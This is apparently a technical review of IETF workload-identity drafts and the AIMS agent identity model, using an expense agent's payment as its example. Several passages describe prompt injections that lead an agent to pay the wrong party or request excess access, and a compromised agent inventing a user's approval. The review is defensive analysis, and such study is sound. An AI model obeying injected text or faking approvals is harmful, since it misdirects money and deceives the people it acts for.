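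Campbell and colleagues suggest that a WIT last for hours, whereas SPIRE's default for a JWT-SVID is five minutes. The longer lifetime does little harm while the private key stays secret, because a copied WIT is useless without the key. But a thief who also takes the key can impersonate the agent until the WIT expires, and the draft defines no way to revoke it.

SPIFFE's counterpart is the WIT-SVID, a WIT whose `sub` claim is a SPIFFE ID. Campbell and colleagues list SPIFFE's support for WITs as beta. Operators can't use WIT-SVIDs and JWT-SVIDs interchangeably. A JWT-SVID validator would reject the WIT above because it doesn't name a recipient, and a WIT validator would reject a JWT-SVID because it doesn't contain a public key.

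### Mutual TLS when nothing sits in between

If the expense agent connects directly to the payments tool, both can present WICs in mutual TLS. Under revision 03 of Salowey and Rosomakho's profile, each side chooses its trusted keys based on the trust domain in the other's certificate, as in SPIFFE. Each side also rejects a certificate that contains no workload identifier or more than one.

The agent also has to check that it has reached the right service. If it connects to `payments.example.com` by name, it must refuse the connection unless the certificate lists that name, even if the workload identifier is correct. Some deployments identify servers only by workload identifier, and there the agent needs to know in advance which identifier to expect. An agent that skipped both checks and accepted any certificate from example.com's authority might send its payments to a compromised marketing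 service.

Salowey and Rosomakho forbid operators from sharing a private key across unrelated workload instances. This rule probably still allows SPIRE to give one key to identical copies of the expense agent on the same machine.

### A payment sent through the gateway

Suppose the expense agent wants to pay 43.20 euros to employee 1182 at 10:10, and the request has to pass through the gateway. The agent's program creates a Workload Proof Token (WPT), a second JWT, and signs it with the private key that matches the WIT. Campbell and Schwenkschuster (2026), in *WIMSE Workload Proof Token*, require four claims in every proof:

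```
header: { "alg": "ES256", "typ": "wpt+jwt" }
claims: { "aud": "https://payments.example.com/payments",
          "exp": 1796465520,
          "jti": "q8Zt...",
          "wth": "R4pC..." }
```

The `aud` claim normally contains the address of the request without its query string. The `exp` claim sets the proof to expire in two minutes, and `jti` is a random identifier that should be unique to each proof. The `wth` claim is a SHA-256 hash of the WIT, which stops anyone from attaching the proof to a different WIT. If the request also carries a token about the user, such as a transaction token, the proof must include a hash of that token in a `tth` or `oth` claim.

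The agent sends both tokens with the payment:

```
POST /payments HTTP/1.1
Host: payments.example.com
Workload-Identity-Token: <the WIT>
Authorization: WPT <the proof token>
Content-Type: application/json

{"employee": 1182, "amount": "43.20", "currency": "EUR", "receipt": "R-5521"}
```

The gateway decrypts the request and forwards it over its own TLS connection with both tokens intact. The payments tool checks the WIT first:

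1. The WIT is a single, well-formed JWT.
2. Its `sub` claim contains one workload identifier. The tool uses the trust domain in that identifier to select the issuer's public keys.
3. Its type is `wit+jwt`.
4. Its signature is valid under one of those keys.
5. Its `cnf` claim contains a public key and names an algorithm.
6. It hasn't expired. The list of checks in the credentials draft omits this one, but the draft's section on errors treats an expired WIT as invalid.

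Then it checks the proof:

7. The request has exactly one `Authorization` header, which uses the WPT scheme and contains one well-formed JWT.
8. The proof's algorithm matches the one in `cnf`.
9. The proof's signature is valid under the public key in `cnf`.
10. Its type is `wpt+jwt`.
11. Its `aud` claim matches the tool's address or an accepted alias.
12. Its `exp` time hasn't passed and isn't unreasonably far in the future.
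13. Its `wth` claim matches the hash of the WIT.
14. The tool hasn't seen its `jti` before. Campbell and Schwenkschuster recommend this check but don't require it.
15. Any `tth` or `oth` hashes match the other tokens in the request.

For check 11, the payments tool must take its list of accepted addresses from trusted configuration. If it used the request's `Host` header instead, an attacker could capture a proof meant for the receipt archive and send it to the payments tool with the archive's address in that header.

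If every check passes, the payments tool knows that a program with the expense agent's private key recently signed a proof for this address.

The proof token takes up the `Authorization` header, which can hold only one credential, so an agent that sends an OAuth access token there, as OAuth clients usually do, can't send a proof token in the same request. Earlier revisions avoided this conflict by giving the proof its own header, and also had a claim for the hash of an access token. Revision 02 (27 August 2026) removed both. Campbell and Schwenkschuster intended this exclusion, because a service that accepted a bearer token as evidence of the caller's identity would lose the benefit of the proof. They allow tokens about the user in other headers. The change still seems likely to inconvenience agents, because many tools they call expect an OAuth token in `Authorization`.

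### Signing the HTTP request

The proof token doesn't cover the method, the query string or the body. Salowey and Sheffer (2026), in *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures*, use the same WIT but sign much more of the request. Their draft is a profile of HTTP Message Signatures, an existing IETF standard for signing chosen parts of a web request. For the same payment, the agent would replace the `Authorization` header with these:

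```
Content-Digest: sha-256=:<hash of the body>:
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@path" "@query" "content-type"
    "content-digest" "workload-identity-token");
    created=1796465400;expires=1796465520;nonce="m2Xw...";
    tag="wimse-workload-to-workload";
    wimse-aud="https://payments.example.com/payments";
    wimse-sign-response
Signature: sig1=:<the signature>:
```

The brackets list the parts of the request that the signature covers. The signature covers the body indirectly, through a hash in the `Content-Digest` header that the payments tool has to recompute. It also covers the parameters after the brackets. In the April revision, Salowey and Sheffer listed `Authorization` and the transaction token header among the headers the agent must sign when present, so an OAuth token can travel in the same request.

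The signature leaves out the host name because gateways often rewrite it. The `wimse-aud` parameter identifies the intended recipient instead, and the payments tool compares it character by character with the values in its configuration, so even an extra trailing slash causes a mismatch. The signature does cover the path, so a gateway that changes `/api/payments` to `/payments` invalidates the signature. The draft doesn't define a way for the gateway to sign the request again, and a new signature would authenticate the gateway rather than the original sender.

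The payments tool can sign its response too. This matters more for an AI agent than for most software, because the agent's program adds the tool's response to the text the model reads. A compromised gateway could change "paid" to "failed" and cause a second payment, or insert a prompt injection. The agent can use the `wimse-sign-response` parameter to require the tool to sign the response with its own key and include the nonce (a random value used once) from the request. The agent must then reject an unsigned response. Signing may be impractical for very large or streamed responses, and a tool that can't sign its response must return an error. The proof token doesn't protect responses.

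### Three attacks at the gateway

The table shows what an attacker could do with each credential if they could read and change traffic at the gateway but didn't have the expense agent's private key.

| Attack | Bearer JWT-SVID | WIT and proof token | WIT and HTTP signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the stolen token in a new request | Works until the token expires | Fails | Fails |
| Resend a captured request | Works until the token expires | Works until the proof expires, unless the tool remembers `jti` values | Works until the signature expires, unless the tool remembers nonces |
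| Alter the body of a request on its way | Works | Works | Fails |

With a stolen JWT-SVID, the attacker can send whatever payments they like until it expires. A WIT alone gives them nothing.

The proof token's main weakness is that it doesn't detect an altered body. The attacker can hold back the agent's request, change the amount to 4,000 euros and the employee to an accomplice, and forward it with the original proof. All 15 checks still succeed. Remembering `jti` values doesn't help, because the payments tool hasn't seen this proof before. Campbell and Schwenkschuster acknowledge that their design doesn't protect against an actively malicious intermediary. With an HTTP signature, the altered body doesn't match the signed hash, so the tool rejects the request. The attacker can still drop the request or change headers that the signature doesn't cover.

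In their comparison, Salowey and Sheffer give some reasons to choose the proof token anyway. It needs only JWT software, which a service that handles WITs already has, and developers could adapt it to message queues and other systems that don't use HTTP. HTTP signatures need an additional library, but for payments that cross a gateway, their protection of the body seems well worth the extra code.

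Like mutual TLS, none of these credentials stops a payment that a prompt injection has persuaded the model to request.

### Replay and relay

A captured request remains the hardest case because the attacker can resend it unchanged. If the payments tool receives the same signed request twice, it may pay employee 1182 twice.

The tool can prevent this by remembering each `jti` or nonce until the proof or signature expires. At 200 requests per second and a five-minute lifetime, it would store 60,000 values, which take only about 1 MB at 16 bytes each. Sharing the list between copies of the tool is harder. If the payments tool runs as ten copies with separate lists, an attacker who can choose which copy receives a request could replay it once to each of the other nine. With an HTTP signature, the same employee would receive nine more payments of 43.20 euros. If the request used a proof token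 instead, the attacker could also change the body each time.

Both drafts recommend this protection but don't require it, since large services may find it hard to synchronise their copies. Salowey and Sheffer explicitly don't claim replay protection as a security goal. They argue that signing most of the message limits the harm, because a replay works only where the service would accept the same request again. This argument is reasonable for reading a receipt but weak for sending money. The payments tool could refuse to pay the same receipt number twice, which would work across all its copies if they share a payments database. An HTTP signature would stop the attacker from changing that number.

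Shorter lifetimes also help, though the machines' clocks then have to agree more closely. Campbell and Schwenkschuster forbid software to log proof tokens by default, because an attacker who finds one in a log soon enough might be able to replay it.

An attacker could also relay a request to a different service. If a compromised receipt archive forwards the expense agent's WIT and proof to the payments tool, the tool rejects them because the proof names the archive as its recipient. Checking the recipient doesn't prevent relaying between services that accept the same recipient value. Campbell and colleagues allow services to share a value but advise operators to analyse this carefully.

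The drafts also allow operators to tie a proof to a particular TLS session, but they don't define how. Doing so would be hard here because the payments tool's TLS session is with the gateway, not the agent.

### Last call and the state of the drafts

The HTTP signature draft seems to be the furthest along of the four protocol drafts. In *WIMSE IETF-126*, a slide deck for an IETF meeting, Salowey and Sheffer requested a last call, a working group's final review before it sends a draft on for publication. Discussion continued on the mailing list into early September (IETF, 2026).

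Some of the disagreement was about where to put the recipient's name. An earlier revision used a new HTTP header, which Salowey and Sheffer came to consider too specialised, so they moved the name into the signature's parameters. During last call, the reviewers' comments led to several further changes in revision 07:

- The signature now covers the path and query separately, in place of a single field that combined them.
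- The payments tool finds the WIMSE signature by its `tag`. The April revision relied on a label when a message had several signatures, as it might if a gateway adds its own.
- Every signed response must include the request's nonce, which prevents a gateway from giving one client's response to another.
- The draft now explains that if only the server's policy calls for a signed response, a gateway can strip the signature without the client noticing. The client has to ask for a signature to be sure of getting one.

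Justin Richer, a co-editor of the HTTP Message Signatures standard, then reviewed the draft as its shepherd, the person who prepares it for publication. Revision 08 incorporates his comments.

The credentials draft apparently hadn't reached last call by 30 October 2026, when the IETF's tracker still listed it as an ordinary working group document with no shepherd. Revision 03 had nevertheless settled several arguments, of which the most important for security was about the `iss` claim. The June text by Campbell and colleagues allowed an issuer's web address to help distribute keys, provided that operators configured the issuer in advance. Revision 03 drops this option. If a service fetched its keys from whatever address appeared in `iss`, anyone who could run an issuer could create an identity that the service would accept.

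The same revision removes a requirement that software support a mapping from network addresses to workload identifiers. To authenticate the service, the caller now just needs the identifier it should expect. Revision 03 also clarifies that WIMSE relies on short lifetimes to limit the damage from a stolen key. Operators may keep a list of revoked tokens, but then every WIT needs a `jti`.

Some inconsistencies remain. The mutual TLS profile requires verifiers to check whether a certificate has been revoked, using a method the operator chooses, but the credentials draft treats revocation lists as optional. A service that rejects a proof token should return HTTP error 401, but one that rejects an HTTP signature must return 400.

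These were the newest revisions as of 30 October 2026:

| Draft | Revision | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 08 | 6 July 2026 |
| Workload Identifier | 04 | 23 October 2026 |
| Workload Credentials | 03 | 30 October 2026 |
| Mutual TLS | 03 | 24 October 2026 |
| Workload Proof Token | 02 | 27 August 2026 |
| HTTP Signatures | 08 | 20 October 2026 |

All six were still Internet-Drafts. A companion guide, *Workload Identity Practices*, had gained the working group's consensus by June, according to the IETF's document list.

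The certificate is much more mature than the token. Campbell and colleagues report that X.509-SVIDs are in wide use and that the security companies Defakto and Teleport have WICs in production. They list Defakto's WIT implementation as alpha and Teleport's as research. The company Cofide has built a proof of concept for HTTP signatures. Salowey and Sheffer have written out the protocol's security goals so that researchers can eventually verify it formally.

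## The AIMS model, which treats an agent as a workload

Any program that can keep a private key can use the WIMSE credentials. Kasselman and colleagues argue that an AI agent is such a program, so a company can name and authenticate it as it does its other software. Their Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) arranges SPIFFE, WIMSE, OAuth and a few other standards in layers. AIMS is a conceptual model with nothing to install, and many companies already run systems that perform some of its functions.

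The argument for the AIMS model is that an agent is a program that calls a model and tools, and workload identity systems already name and authenticate such programs. Engineers should therefore assemble existing standards for agents instead of inventing new ones. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, a first-person account of how the draft began, calls the problem an "assembly gap" because new proposals for agent identity kept reinventing token formats and credential lifecycles that already worked elsewhere.

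The obvious reply is that an agent's code doesn't fix its behaviour, because a model chooses each step while the program runs.

### Whether an agent is just a program

Kasselman and colleagues treat the model as a separate service outside the workload, and the agent has to authenticate to it. If example.com switched models or rewrote the agent's standing instructions, the agent might behave quite differently under the same SPIFFE ID.

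The agent is still a workload. A database runs whatever query it receives and a browser runs whatever script a page contains, yet both are ordinary software. The program also limits what the model can do. If the expense agent gives the model only a receipt reader and the payments tool, the model can't delete a server, whatever text it produces. The limit is much weaker for an agent that lets the model run shell commands.

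Some participants at the WIMSE group's July 2026 meeting still objected to treating agents as workloads, according to the IETF notes. One asked for the draft to separate the two, and another opposed adoption because it conflated definitions. A third doubted that all agents are workloads and asked whether a program with only a client ID and a secret would count. The WIMSE architecture draft defines a workload broadly enough to include such a program. But calling the program a workload achieves little, because no identity system has checked it or issued it a credential.

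### Whether existing systems already cover it

Inside a company's own network, SPIRE can identify a container whether or not the program in it calls a model. Some outside services are starting to accept workload identities too. At an online meeting in June, Kasselman and his co-author Jeff Lombardo shared documentation showing that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake support workload identity federation.

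Most public APIs seem to be further behind. According to API Evangelist's *WIMSE*, an August 2026 scan of the site's API catalogue found only 13 providers whose machine-readable descriptions declared mutual TLS. Others may support it without declaring it, but the result fits the site's view that workload identity is still used mostly inside private networks.

The reply about behaviour is stronger here, because an agent's requests are harder to predict from its name. An administrator who has read the payroll report's code knows roughly which queries it will send to a database, so a rule that admits it by name may be safe enough. The expense agent uses the same name whether it is sending a legitimate reimbursement or a payment requested by a prompt injection. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, an account of themes from the IETF's November meeting, Flanagan (2026)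 makes the related point that knowing which software sent a request reveals "remarkably little" about whether to allow it. Authorization and monitoring therefore matter more for agents than for ordinary software.

### Whether assembling standards is enough

The conclusion seems right for names, credentials and authentication. Using a model doesn't change how a program proves that it holds a key, and a new protocol would have to deal with expiry, replay and key distribution again. The case is weaker for authorization, where agents differ most from other software.

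Some of the "existing" parts are also unfinished. Revision 03 of the draft (6 July 2026) has 40 normative references, the documents an implementer is supposed to follow. Eleven are still Internet-Drafts, including all five from WIMSE.

These drafts can become incompatible as they change. Revision 03 describes a workload proof token with its own HTTP header, but the proof token draft removed that header in August. Anyone building from the July text would have to find out that the proof token now conflicts with an OAuth access token, and use mutual TLS or an HTTP signature instead.

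### What each layer requires

Each layer of AIMS depends on those below it, while policy and compliance apply to every layer. The table follows revision 03, the last version before WIMSE adopted the draft.

| Layer | Main requirement | Standards | Left open or out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique, stable name for every agent | WIMSE identifier, such as a SPIFFE ID | – |
| Credentials | Cryptographic proof of the name, with an expiry time | X.509 certificate, WIT, JWT-SVID | Hardware protection for keys is optional |
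| Provisioning | Automatic issue and renewal after checks | SPIFFE, among others | Which checks to make and what evidence to accept |
| Authentication | Proof of identity to models, tools and other agents | Mutual TLS, workload proof token, HTTP signature | – |
| Authorization | Limited access, with any user still visible | OAuth and its extensions | Turning a task into permissions |
| Monitoring and remediation | Audit logs and prompt enforcement of revocations | OpenID Shared Signals Framework | – |
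| Policy | Rules for all the layers above | None | Policy model and format |
| Compliance | Comparison of observed behaviour with policy | None | Compliance criteria |

Each agent gets exactly one identifier, which must stay the same for the lifetime of the workload identity because access rules and audit records refer to it. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern for agent identity, partly because they are bearer credentials. Yet they accept the JWT-SVID, which is a short-lived bearer token. Their objection to bearer credentials would make a certificate or a WIT preferable wherever the receiving service accepts one. If an older system accepts none of these credentials, the agent may exchange its main credential for one that works there.

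Provisioning includes what the draft calls posture assessment, in which the issuer evaluates signals about the agent, its software and its surroundings. SPIRE's attestation is one form of this. Other signals include hardware evidence, records of where the software came from, and an operator's assertion. The result can determine whether the agent gets a credential, which name the credential contains and how long it lasts. Example.com might give the expense agent a one-hour certificate on a fully patched machine and a ten-minute one elsewhere. The draft doesn't require any particular signal, so a company could follow AIMS by checking a security chip or by relying only on an administrator's assertion.

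The draft also bars the language model from any access to the agent's credentials.

### How an agent gets permission

An agent receives a *mission*, usually in natural language, such as "Reimburse everyone who went to Lisbon last week." This mission doesn't specify any permissions, so something has to work out that the agent needs to read certain travel records and pay certain people up to certain amounts. Kasselman and colleagues expect this to happen in a planning step before the agent requests access, but they put the method out of scope, which leaves out one of the harder problems. If the model does the planning, a prompt injection in material it has already read could make it request more access than the mission needs.

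Once the agent has identified what it needs, it acts as an OAuth client. An employee who lets it read her receipts should ideally log in with a phishing-resistant method such as a passkey. The agent then authenticates to the authorization server with its workload credential instead of a stored client secret. This is probably the most useful connection AIMS makes between the two sets of standards.

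If the access token is a JWT, its `client_id` claim identifies the agent and its `sub` claim identifies the employee. The storage service must use both to decide whether to return the receipts.

A tool can publish metadata that identifies its authorization server, and an agent can host its client details at a web address, so the two need not register with each other first. This partly answers Segat's objection that people have to configure SPIFFE federation before an agent has determined which services it needs. The authorization server still has to decide whether to trust a client it has not encountered before.

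Suppose the expense agent is about to pay someone 4,000 euros and asks the employee to confirm in a chat window. Under AIMS, her click isn't sufficient authorization. The agent's own program displays the window and reports the answer, so a faulty or compromised agent could invent her approval. The authorization server has to grant the permission itself. It could do so after asking her to confirm through a notification on her phone, using the OpenID protocol Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). CIBA is poorly suited to approvals in the middle of a task, and Kasselman and colleagues expect that this may need further design work.

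AIMS puts communication between tools out of scope but gives some advice on it. If the payments tool needs to call a bank, it should exchange the agent's access token for a new one rather than forward it. If it forwarded the token, the bank or anyone who broke into the bank could use it against the payments tool.

### Watching what an agent does

The monitoring layer requires tamper-evident logs. These must record at least:

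- the agent's identifier
- the user or system it acts for, if any
- the tool or resource
- the requested action and the decision
- the time and a transaction or request identifier
- any posture or risk information that influenced the decision
- revocations and other remediation, with their causes.

After a fraudulent payment, these records would identify the agent, the employee and the tool. They might not show that a line on a receipt caused the payment, because the minimum list doesn't include the text the model read. A company that wants to investigate prompt injections should probably log that text too.

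Services can also notify each other of changes through the Shared Signals Framework. If an employee leaves, example.com's account system could send a message that her account is disabled, and a payments tool that receives it must stop accepting cached tokens issued on her behalf, even if they haven't expired. But subscribing to these messages is optional, so a tool that doesn't subscribe might keep accepting a token until it expires.

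### From individual draft to working group

AIMS grew out of a narrower document, *Agent-to-Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman and Lombardo, 2026), dated 21 January 2026. Yaroslav Rosomakho of Zscaler and Brian Campbell of Ping Identity, who have both written WIMSE drafts, joined Kasselman and Lombardo for the broader AIMS draft, whose first revision appeared on 2 March. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), a separate proposal by Ni and Liu of Huawei, also proposes giving agents their own identities and credentials through WIMSE. Its latest revision appeared two days before the AIMS draft.

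No IETF working group was the obvious one to take on the draft. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) announced it to the OAuth working group because much of it relied on that group's work, and also sent it to WIMSE and to a mailing list on communication between agents. At the IETF's March meeting, Kasselman and colleagues suggested that OAuth, WIMSE or a new group could take it on, or that an area director could sponsor it.

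Nick Steele of OpenAI became a co-author in revision 01, later in March, and Aaron Parecki of Okta joined in revision 02 on 1 June. Revision 02 also changed the abstract's description of the proposal from "a model" to "best practices", added the section on missions, and merged a separate attestation layer into provisioning. Revision 03, on 6 July, added the ban on models accessing credentials, explained how SPIFFE's credential formats relate to those of WIMSE, and revised the use of formal requirement words such as "MUST".

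WIMSE considered the draft at its online meeting on 3 June. According to the notes in IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Paul Carleton said that the question of how agents should authenticate came up in every conversation with enterprises about MCP. Charles Eckel, the area director who oversees the group, thought the work fit the spirit of the group's charter but did not clearly match any of the listed work items. He also wanted the group to finish its existing drafts first. The charter, reproduced in IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts*, cites as a problem the many isolated ways in which companies have combined OAuth, JWTs and SPIFFE, so a guide to combining them seems well within the group's purpose.

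The draft by Kasselman and colleagues had strong support at the July meeting, so Justin Richer, who chairs the group with Kasselman, promised a call for adoption. By 9 September, the IETF's record listed the draft as adopted and replaced by `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`.

### Sheffer's review

Yaron Sheffer, a co-author of two WIMSE drafts, reviewed the text on 3 June. He strongly supported the project but raised 16 points, which Songbo Bu's reply (2026) quotes in full. At that day's meeting he had said the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards". His main objection in the review was that it never explained when a workload credential is enough without OAuth.

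Suppose the expense agent makes a routine payment through a tool in its own trust domain, without using any employee's authority. The tool can verify the agent's identity, check a local rule and decide in one round trip. With OAuth, the agent first has to get an access token, and example.com has to run an authorization server. Sheffer accepted that OAuth could be worthwhile when permissions change from task to task, when the tool needs to know whose authority the agent is using, or when a call crosses trust domains. He proposed WIMSE alone as the baseline for calls within one domain, with OAuth added only when a call has to carry delegated authority.

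Revision 03 contains no such rule. According to the IETF notes, Campbell suggested a simpler division at the July meeting, with OAuth used outside the trust domain and WIMSE inside it. Inside the domain, a transaction token would carry details about the user. Both approaches would allow the routine payment without an access token. They may not differ much for delegated calls either, since the OAuth working group also designed the transaction token.

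Sheffer also asked whether the WIT and the access token should have the same `sub` claim. Revision 03 implies that they shouldn't when the agent acts for someone else, because the WIT's `sub` identifies the agent and the access token's `sub` identifies the employee. A developer who assumed they had to match would reject valid requests, so stating this explicitly would help.

His other central objection concerned the document's status. It was labelled Informational, a category for documents that don't set a standard, but it was full of formal requirements. Sheffer thought it should aim to be a Best Current Practice (BCP), which recommends how to do something, or a full standard. Revision 03 includes the statement that the document "defines best current practices", but is still labelled Informational in its header. The WIMSE charter permits either Informational or BCP for documents about practice.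 The choice matters to buyers because a vendor could advertise that its product meets every "MUST" in AIMS even if the IETF never intended AIMS as a standard.

Revision 03 met only a few of the other substantive points:

| Sheffer's point | Revision 03 |
|---|---|
| Agents bought or rented from other companies fit the model poorly | Not addressed |
| Policies may need a common format across organisations | Still out of scope |
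| The draft doesn't explain how to withdraw credentials or retire identifiers | Not addressed |
| Exchanging access tokens for transaction tokens and back is circular | Still allowed, with no explanation of how permissions carry over |
| The model must not have access to credentials | Added as a requirement |
| Posture checks could accompany individual messages | Covers checks only at issue and renewal |
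| Long-lived audio, video and text streams may need separate treatment | Not addressed |
| User consent is distinct from delegation through OAuth | No separate discussion |
| The CIBA passage needs a citation and should consider an agent that exceeds its authority | Citation added, but not the threat |
| The MCP reference should point to a specific feature | Still cites MCP as a whole |
| The draft confuses SPIFFE's credential formats with those of WIMSE | Corrected |

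The policy objection seems the most important one still open in July. Leaving policy to each deployment lets Example.com choose any format for its own rules, but it doesn't help two companies exchange rules. Example.com and the card company may need to exchange rules about what the expense agent can do if the agent calls the card company's payments tool.

Sheffer's remaining suggestions were editorial. They included using the acronym AIMS consistently or dropping it, and replacing "system" with "framework" or "model" because the functions may be spread over many systems. The working group kept the acronym and put it in the name of the adopted draft.

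### Reception and early use

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also published a series of blog posts on agent identity, authentication and authorization. *Back to the Future: Why Agentic AI Needs a Strong Identity Foundation* (Fisher, 2026) opened the series on 27 August, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October. The second title uses the full name of AIMS in the plural, which suggests that the term is spreading but doesn't show that NIST endorses the IETF model.

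By May, a developer had published an experimental Go package based on the first revision, according to pkg.go.dev's *aims* (2026), though the listing showed no other packages that used it. In August, Anthropic's Carleton published *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), an Internet-Draft that lists AIMS among its keywords and appears to adapt the model for a particular use.

Outsiders will find it hard to measure how widely companies use AIMS. As API Evangelist pointed out before the adoption, a framework has no header or web address of its own to look for. Researchers can only check for the parts, such as published OAuth metadata or the ability to issue a token limited to one user's authority. A provider might support all of them without having heard of AIMS.

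Disputes over privacy may grow as personal agents spread. Flanagan worries that services could link one person's activities in different places through the information they exchange to establish trust in an agent. An agent's requests can also reveal far more than web browsing does. For example, an airline would learn about a traveler's medical condition and secret job interview from a request for a cheap flight that accommodates both.

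Kasselman and colleagues require deployments to keep a user's identity from unrelated services, and recommend putting as little personal information in tokens as possible. They also want stable identifiers so that auditors can trace an agent's actions across services, but those identifiers could help someone build a profile of the user. That risk is probably acceptable for the expense agent, because example.com already knows its employees and needs to account for its money. It is harder to justify for an agent that manages one person's health, job search and shopping under a single name.

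## What an agent identifier should name

AIMS requires exactly one identifier for each agent but doesn't specify how to count agents. Suppose example.com runs four copies of the expense agent, and each copy handles 200 expense claims a day. The company could count that as one agent, four, or 800 a day, depending on whether it names the program, the running copies or the tasks.

If all four copies of the expense agent share a name, the payments tool can block the agent entirely, but it can't block only the copy that is misbehaving. If every task has its own name, the tool can cut off a single task, but nobody can write a rule for that name before it exists.

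### What a name could refer to

Revision 01 of the identifier draft by Rosomakho and Salowey, from December 2025, has sample names for a role, for one instance of a role, for an exact version of the code, and for an opaque string that makes sense only alongside a separate database. An AI agent also has a prompt, a set of tools and a model, and it may split its work into tasks and subagents, so it offers more candidates:

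| The name refers to | What the payments tool could decide | What it costs to issue |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's program | Whether this software may make payments at all | One registration entry |
| A configured agent (prompt, tools and model version) | Whether finance has approved this configuration | A new name after every change, and evidence of what the program loaded |
| A running instance | Whether to block one copy | An entry for each copy, and rules that cope with unpredictable names |
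| A session or task | Whether a payment belongs to this task, and when access should end | A name for each task, from software that knows when tasks start and stop |
| A subagent | Whether this part of the work needs payment access | A name for each subagent, and usually a separate process |

Naming the program is easy, but the name can be too broad even when there is only one copy. Many agents run on general-purpose frameworks, so the expense agent could share all its code with an agent that screens job applicants, and a hash of the code wouldn't distinguish them. In Kubernetes, the administrator can distinguish them by giving each its own service account, which in effect names the role.

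An identifier that names an agent's exact configuration would be more informative. But if developers edit the prompt three times a week, the agent will have about 150 names a year, and every service with a rule about the agent will have to update it for each new name. The issuer would also need evidence of the prompt and model in use, which SPIRE's ordinary checks don't collect.

### Why copies of a service share one name

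*Agent Identity and Access Management*, an article from the networking company Solo.io, describes the usual practice in Istio, a system that secures connections between services in a Kubernetes cluster. When a pod starts, it exchanges its service account token for a certificate with a name such as `spiffe://acme-bank.com/ns/default/sa/trading-agent-sa`. If the administrator runs four replicas, all four use the same service account and so get the same name.

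This suits a web server, whose replicas keep little state and are interchangeable. If four replicas are running, Kubernetes can add a fifth during a busy hour, and every rule that admits the first four will also admit the fifth.

Solo.io argues that shared names fit agents badly because copies of an agent can behave differently. In its example, a trading agent starts buying cryptocurrency at 3 a.m. Its permissions allow the trades, but this copy has built up unusual context from the market patterns it has processed. Three other copies with the same code have developed different strategies. An auditor who sees only the shared name can't tell which copy made the trades, so Solo.io proposes a name for each copy, ending in `/instance/001`, `/instance/002` and so on.

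The argument is convincing for audit, but the copy may be the wrong thing to name. The trading agents differ because of their accumulated context, and context doesn't always belong to one copy. If the expense agent starts every claim with an empty context, its four copies are about as interchangeable as web servers, and a prompt injection affects one claim. An instance name would then only trace a fraudulent payment to the 200 claims that copy handled that day. If the copies keep their memory in a shared database, one poisoned entry could affect all four and survive a restart.

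Instance names also complicate authorization, as Solo.io acknowledges in its article. Kubernetes may replace a copy at any time, so an administrator can't list the permitted names in advance. A rule could admit everything under `/expense-agent/instance/`, but it would treat all copies alike, as a shared name does, so the instance names would help only in the logs.

The payments tool could get some of that detail just by logging each caller's public key, since copies on different machines have different keys. But SPIRE replaces the key every 30 minutes by default, so one copy would appear under 48 keys a day. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), an Internet-Draft dated 4 July (revision 00), forbids identifiers derived from keys because every rotation would make the same agent look like a new one.

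### A stable name with changing details

The main alternative is to keep the name stable and put whatever varies into signed claims or logs. In Carleton's August draft, an agent's identifier is an opaque string that never changes and is never reassigned to another agent. Separate claims contain the agent's display name, groups, roles and working context, such as a chat channel. Services map these claims to permissions and are not allowed to interpret parts of the identifier. For example, a rule could let any agent with the role `payer` in the group `finance` make payments.

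McGuinness keeps the OAuth client ID for the platform that runs the agents and adds separate claims for the instance and its model. For the expense agent, they might look like this:

```
{ "agent_instance_id": "https://agents.example.com/instances/sess-9f2c",
  "agent_platform": "https://agents.example.com/runtime/v3",
  "agent_model": { "id": "example-model", "version": "5.2" } }
```

If the authorization server passes these details on, the payments tool could accept the expense agent but refuse model versions that finance hasn't approved, and log the session.

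An agent that runs for months will change its credentials, sessions and machines. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoulAuth* that the records should still identify it as the same agent after these changes. Editing its profile today also shouldn't change who appears to have made a payment last March. They built an open-source identity system on this principle but report that it conforms only partially, with one remaining gap in tying historical records to the stable identity.

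Claims can go out of date because they describe the agent at the moment of issue. If the platform switches the expense agent to a new model five minutes after the agent gets a one-hour token, the token will name the old model for another 55 minutes. After such a change, McGuinness requires fresh evidence before the agent can get more tokens, but the authorization server can't detect a platform that ignores the rule. The claims also help only if services read them, and many older services probably check only the name.

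A stable name still seems the better default. With one name for the expense agent's role, administrators could write lasting rules, and a claim identifying the task would help investigators find the receipt behind a bad payment. Separate names are worthwhile mainly when two agents need different permissions.

### What the WIMSE and AIMS rules allow

The WIMSE architecture (Salowey et al.) permits almost any of these choices. It lets an identifier represent a logical workload, a service or a specific instance, and requires recipients to interpret it as the issuing trust domain intends. No standard marker shows which kind an identifier represents, so the card company would have to ask example.com. If the card company guessed wrong and blocked a name after a fraudulent payment, it might stop every reimbursement at example.com when it meant to stop one copy of the agent.

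AIMS has a stricter rule, which prevents an operator from giving the same agent two names, but it doesn't settle whether all four copies should share one. Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload, which may have many instances, so the natural reading gives all four copies the same name. An operator who considers each copy an agent could also comply by naming each one separately.

This may conflict with a useful pattern in the architecture draft. A workload can present a TLS certificate to a gateway and a WIT to the service behind it, and the two credentials may contain different names, such as the instance in the certificate and the logical workload in the WIT. Salowey and colleagues recommend logging both names where relevant, which would provide a stable name for rules and a precise one for investigations. Under revision 03 of AIMS, an agent apparently couldn't have both as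 workload identifiers. It could still carry an instance label as an attribute, because Kasselman and colleagues allow credentials to include workload metadata.

### Software and instances at IETF 127

OAuth has a similar ambiguity. An agent platform may register one client ID and run a separate session under it for every user or task. McGuinness points out that all those sessions then look like one client to an MCP server.

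The OAuth working group returned to the subject several times in 2026. At an online meeting on 1 June, participants asked whether WIMSE identities could settle the question of agent identity, and discussed an instance identifier separate from a "class identifier" (IETF, 2026). In September, the group began a series of meetings on whether OAuth's older assumptions still hold for agents and other new uses (Flanagan, *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, 2026).

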